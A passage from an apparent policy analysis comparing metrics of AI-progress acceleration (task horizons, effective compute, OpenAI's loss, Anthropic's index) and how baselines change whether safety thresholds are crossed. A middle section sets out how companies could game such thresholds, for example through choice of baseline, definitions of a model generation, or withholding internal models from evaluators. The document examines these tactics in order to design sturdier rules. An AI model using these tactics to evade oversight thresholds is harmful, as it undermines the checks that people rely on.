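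Suppose, for example, that two companies each start at 8 index points a year and double to 16, one in September 2024 and the other in October 2025. The evaluator uses METR's baseline period, March 2024 to October 2025. The company that sped up early averaged about 13.5 points a year over that period, so its multiplier is 1.2x, while the company that sped up later has a multiplier of 2x. Dividing the companies' average current rate by their average baseline rate gives 1.5x. A similar effect may have contributed to METR's lower figure for all developers, although METR offered other explanations.

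nostalgebraist also suspects that Anthropic's speedup came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which OpenAI had adopted earlier, rather than from AI help with research. METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, but Cotra notes that its reasons for this are redacted. The ratio itself is no help here, since either cause could produce a doubling.

OpenAI's loss ratio was also high because progress was unusually slow in its baseline years. In the earlier illustration, replacing those years with 2018–2024 reduced the multiplier in effective compute from 8.7x to between 2x and 4x. On a logarithmic scale, this closes at least half of the gap between OpenAI's 8.7x and Anthropic's 1.9x. Much of the apparent disagreement between metrics therefore comes from a difference in baselines.

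The estimated change in pace also depends on the shape of the trend line. dprkay fitted Anthropic's index with a one-off jump at Claude Mythos Preview followed by a faster trend. The new slope was 1.63 times the old one, because the jump accounted for some of the gain that METR had attributed to a faster pace. This is an informal refit of a published chart, but it matches the data fairly well. In its assessment, METR argues against a jump with no change in slope, whereas dprkay's fit has both a jump and a steeper slope.

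### The results in one table

The table applies a 2x and a 5x threshold to each result. The 81x year is hypothetical because none of the three companies has published a figure for its effective compute in 2026. "Borderline" means rounding or the known uncertainty could change the answer.

| Metric | Baseline | Multiplier | Crosses 2x? | Crosses 5x? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task horizon, doubling every 105 days | Seven months, 2019 to early 2025 | 2.0x | Borderline | No |
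| Task horizon, doubling every 105 days | Four months, 2024 | 1.2x | No | No |
| Effective compute, hypothetical 81x year | 9x a year, Anthropic's illustration | 2.0x | Yes, exactly | No |
| Effective compute, hypothetical 81x year | 35x a year, Anthropic's estimate for 2018–2024 | 1.24x | No | No |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | 2022 to February 2026 | 7.1x | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's loss, converted to effective compute | 11.8x a year, 2018–2024 without post-training | 2x to 4x | Borderline at the low end | No |
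| Anthropic's index | March 2024 to October 2025 | 1.9x | Borderline | No |
| Anthropic's index | Trend line published in April 2026 | 2.1x | Borderline | No |
| Anthropic's index, with a jump at Mythos Preview | Pace before Mythos Preview | 1.6x | No | No |
| Anthropic's index, with all developers' models | March 2024 to October 2025 | 1.4x | No | No |
| Epoch's index after February 2026 | Its earlier trend | About 1x, since the trend did not break | No | No |
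| Code merged per person at Anthropic | 2021–2024 | 8x | Not applicable: this measures researchers' output | Not applicable |
| Model generations at OpenAI | 2024 | No figure: OpenAI has not defined a generation | Unknown | Unknown |
| "AI progress" at Google | "Historical rates" | No figure: Google names no metric or years | Unknown | Google has no 5x threshold |
| Aggregate capabilities at Anthropic | Progress without significant AI help | No figure: nobody can observe this baseline directly | Yes, according to Anthropic's forecast | Unknown |

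The table omits the earlier rough estimates for model generations (0.4x to 7.5x) and for the no-AI baseline (about 1.7x) because placing them beside the other figures would make them look more precise than they are.

### Which choice changes the result most

The choice of metric makes the largest difference. OpenAI's loss easily passes 5x, while Anthropic's index and the task horizon do not pass it in any valid comparison, whatever the baseline. The choice of baseline has the second-largest effect, and it matters most near a threshold. Changing the baseline can reduce a doubling of the task horizon to an increase of one sixth, and can bring OpenAI's loss back below 5x.

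This order partly reflects the unusual events of 2026. If OpenAI's pretraining had progressed steadily before February, its loss ratio would have been much closer to the others. A company drafting a threshold should therefore choose the metric and the baseline together, then calculate the multiplier for several past years before adopting the rule. The company can then fix a rule that would have counted a mere recovery from two bad years as a fivefold acceleration.

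It should also decide how to treat a near miss, such as the 1.97x that Brinsa reported for one of Anthropic's leading indicators. A rounding rule prevents disputes over whether 1.97x meets a 2x threshold.

### Which combinations are easiest to game

Counting model generations against a 2024 baseline gives the company the most freedom, because the company decides both what counts as a generation and when to release each one. It could cross or avoid a 5x threshold without changing its research.

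A company can also easily manipulate its own index measured against its own past, because it selects the tests and the models. According to Mowshowitz, leaving out Anthropic's recent internal models would lower the estimate from about 1.9x to 1.7x. Given METR's range, a company that chose its method after seeing the results could defend a figure above or below 2x.

The company will prefer a fast recent year as the baseline if it wants to avoid safeguards, and a slow one if it wants to impress investors. Merged code would be a useful metric for impressing investors, since staff can produce more of it without making better models.

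A public metric with fixed dates, such as the doubling time of task horizons, is harder to manipulate because outsiders can recalculate it. Disputes about how long the tasks take people would also have little effect on the doubling time. ErnestScribbler found that including failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47% but hardly changed the doubling time. The company could still keep its best model out of METR's results by not releasing it, so a good rule would let an outside evaluator run the same tests on internal models.

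### What to do when the metrics disagree

Using several metrics makes manipulation harder, but the metrics can disagree. In 2026, a company could have had a loss curve at 7x and a capability index still on trend. If its policy named both metrics without explaining how to combine them, its leaders could have defended either verdict on whether progress had accelerated. They would also have chosen already knowing which verdict would require them to slow down.

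One solution is to count how many metrics cross the threshold. In the earlier example of four quarterly releases, a test detected a true doubling 74% of the time. It would give a false alarm about 2.5% of the time if progress had not sped up. With three such metrics and independent errors, the possible rules perform as follows:

| The company acts when the threshold is crossed on | Chance of detecting a true doubling | Chance of a false alarm |
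|---|---|---|
| Any one metric | 98% | 7% |
| At least two metrics | 83% | 0.2% |
| All three metrics | 41% | Almost zero |

Requiring all three metrics to agree would miss most real doublings at this stage, though each alone would catch about three quarters of them. Requiring two out of three seems a good compromise. But real metrics are often based on the same models and similar tests, so their errors overlap and combining them helps less than it does in the table.

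Counting also assumes that the metrics disagree only because of noise. Loss and a capability index can disagree because pretraining has sped up and the finished models do not yet reflect it. In that case, two slower metrics would override the one that gave the earliest warning.

It is better to give each metric a different purpose. A company with a 2x threshold could write:

The company has crossed the threshold if its capability index rises at twice the published baseline rate. If pretraining loss or the task horizon improves at twice its baseline rate first, the company applies its milder safeguards immediately. Within 90 days, it gives outside reviewers an explanation of why the metrics differ and a prediction that would fail if the explanation were wrong. If the reviewers reject the explanation or the prediction fails, the company treats the threshold as crossed.

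Under this rule, OpenAI's loss record would have led to milder safeguards and a review, but not immediately to full safeguards. OpenAI might have given the same explanation as the forum critic gw, that it was applying a backlog of research and unused compute. If that is right, the loss curve should flatten once the backlog runs out, so another year of decline at the new pace would make the explanation much less plausible. If METR's explanation about output tokens is right, models with similar losses should differ in how much they gain from writing more before they answer, which OpenAI could test directly.

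The same problem arises for limits on how capable a model may become. Kaplan describes a proposal by Pachocki that each developer adopt common limits based on loss "and other measurements", and not pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a particular milestone. Kaplan welcomes the work on shared measures, but thinks that loss has three drawbacks as a basis for limits and that a complete system would need to mitigate them. Developers should agree before training a model whether they must stop if it reaches the limit on loss but not on the other measurements, because a developer that has already paid for the training run has a strong reason to choose the more lenient measurement.
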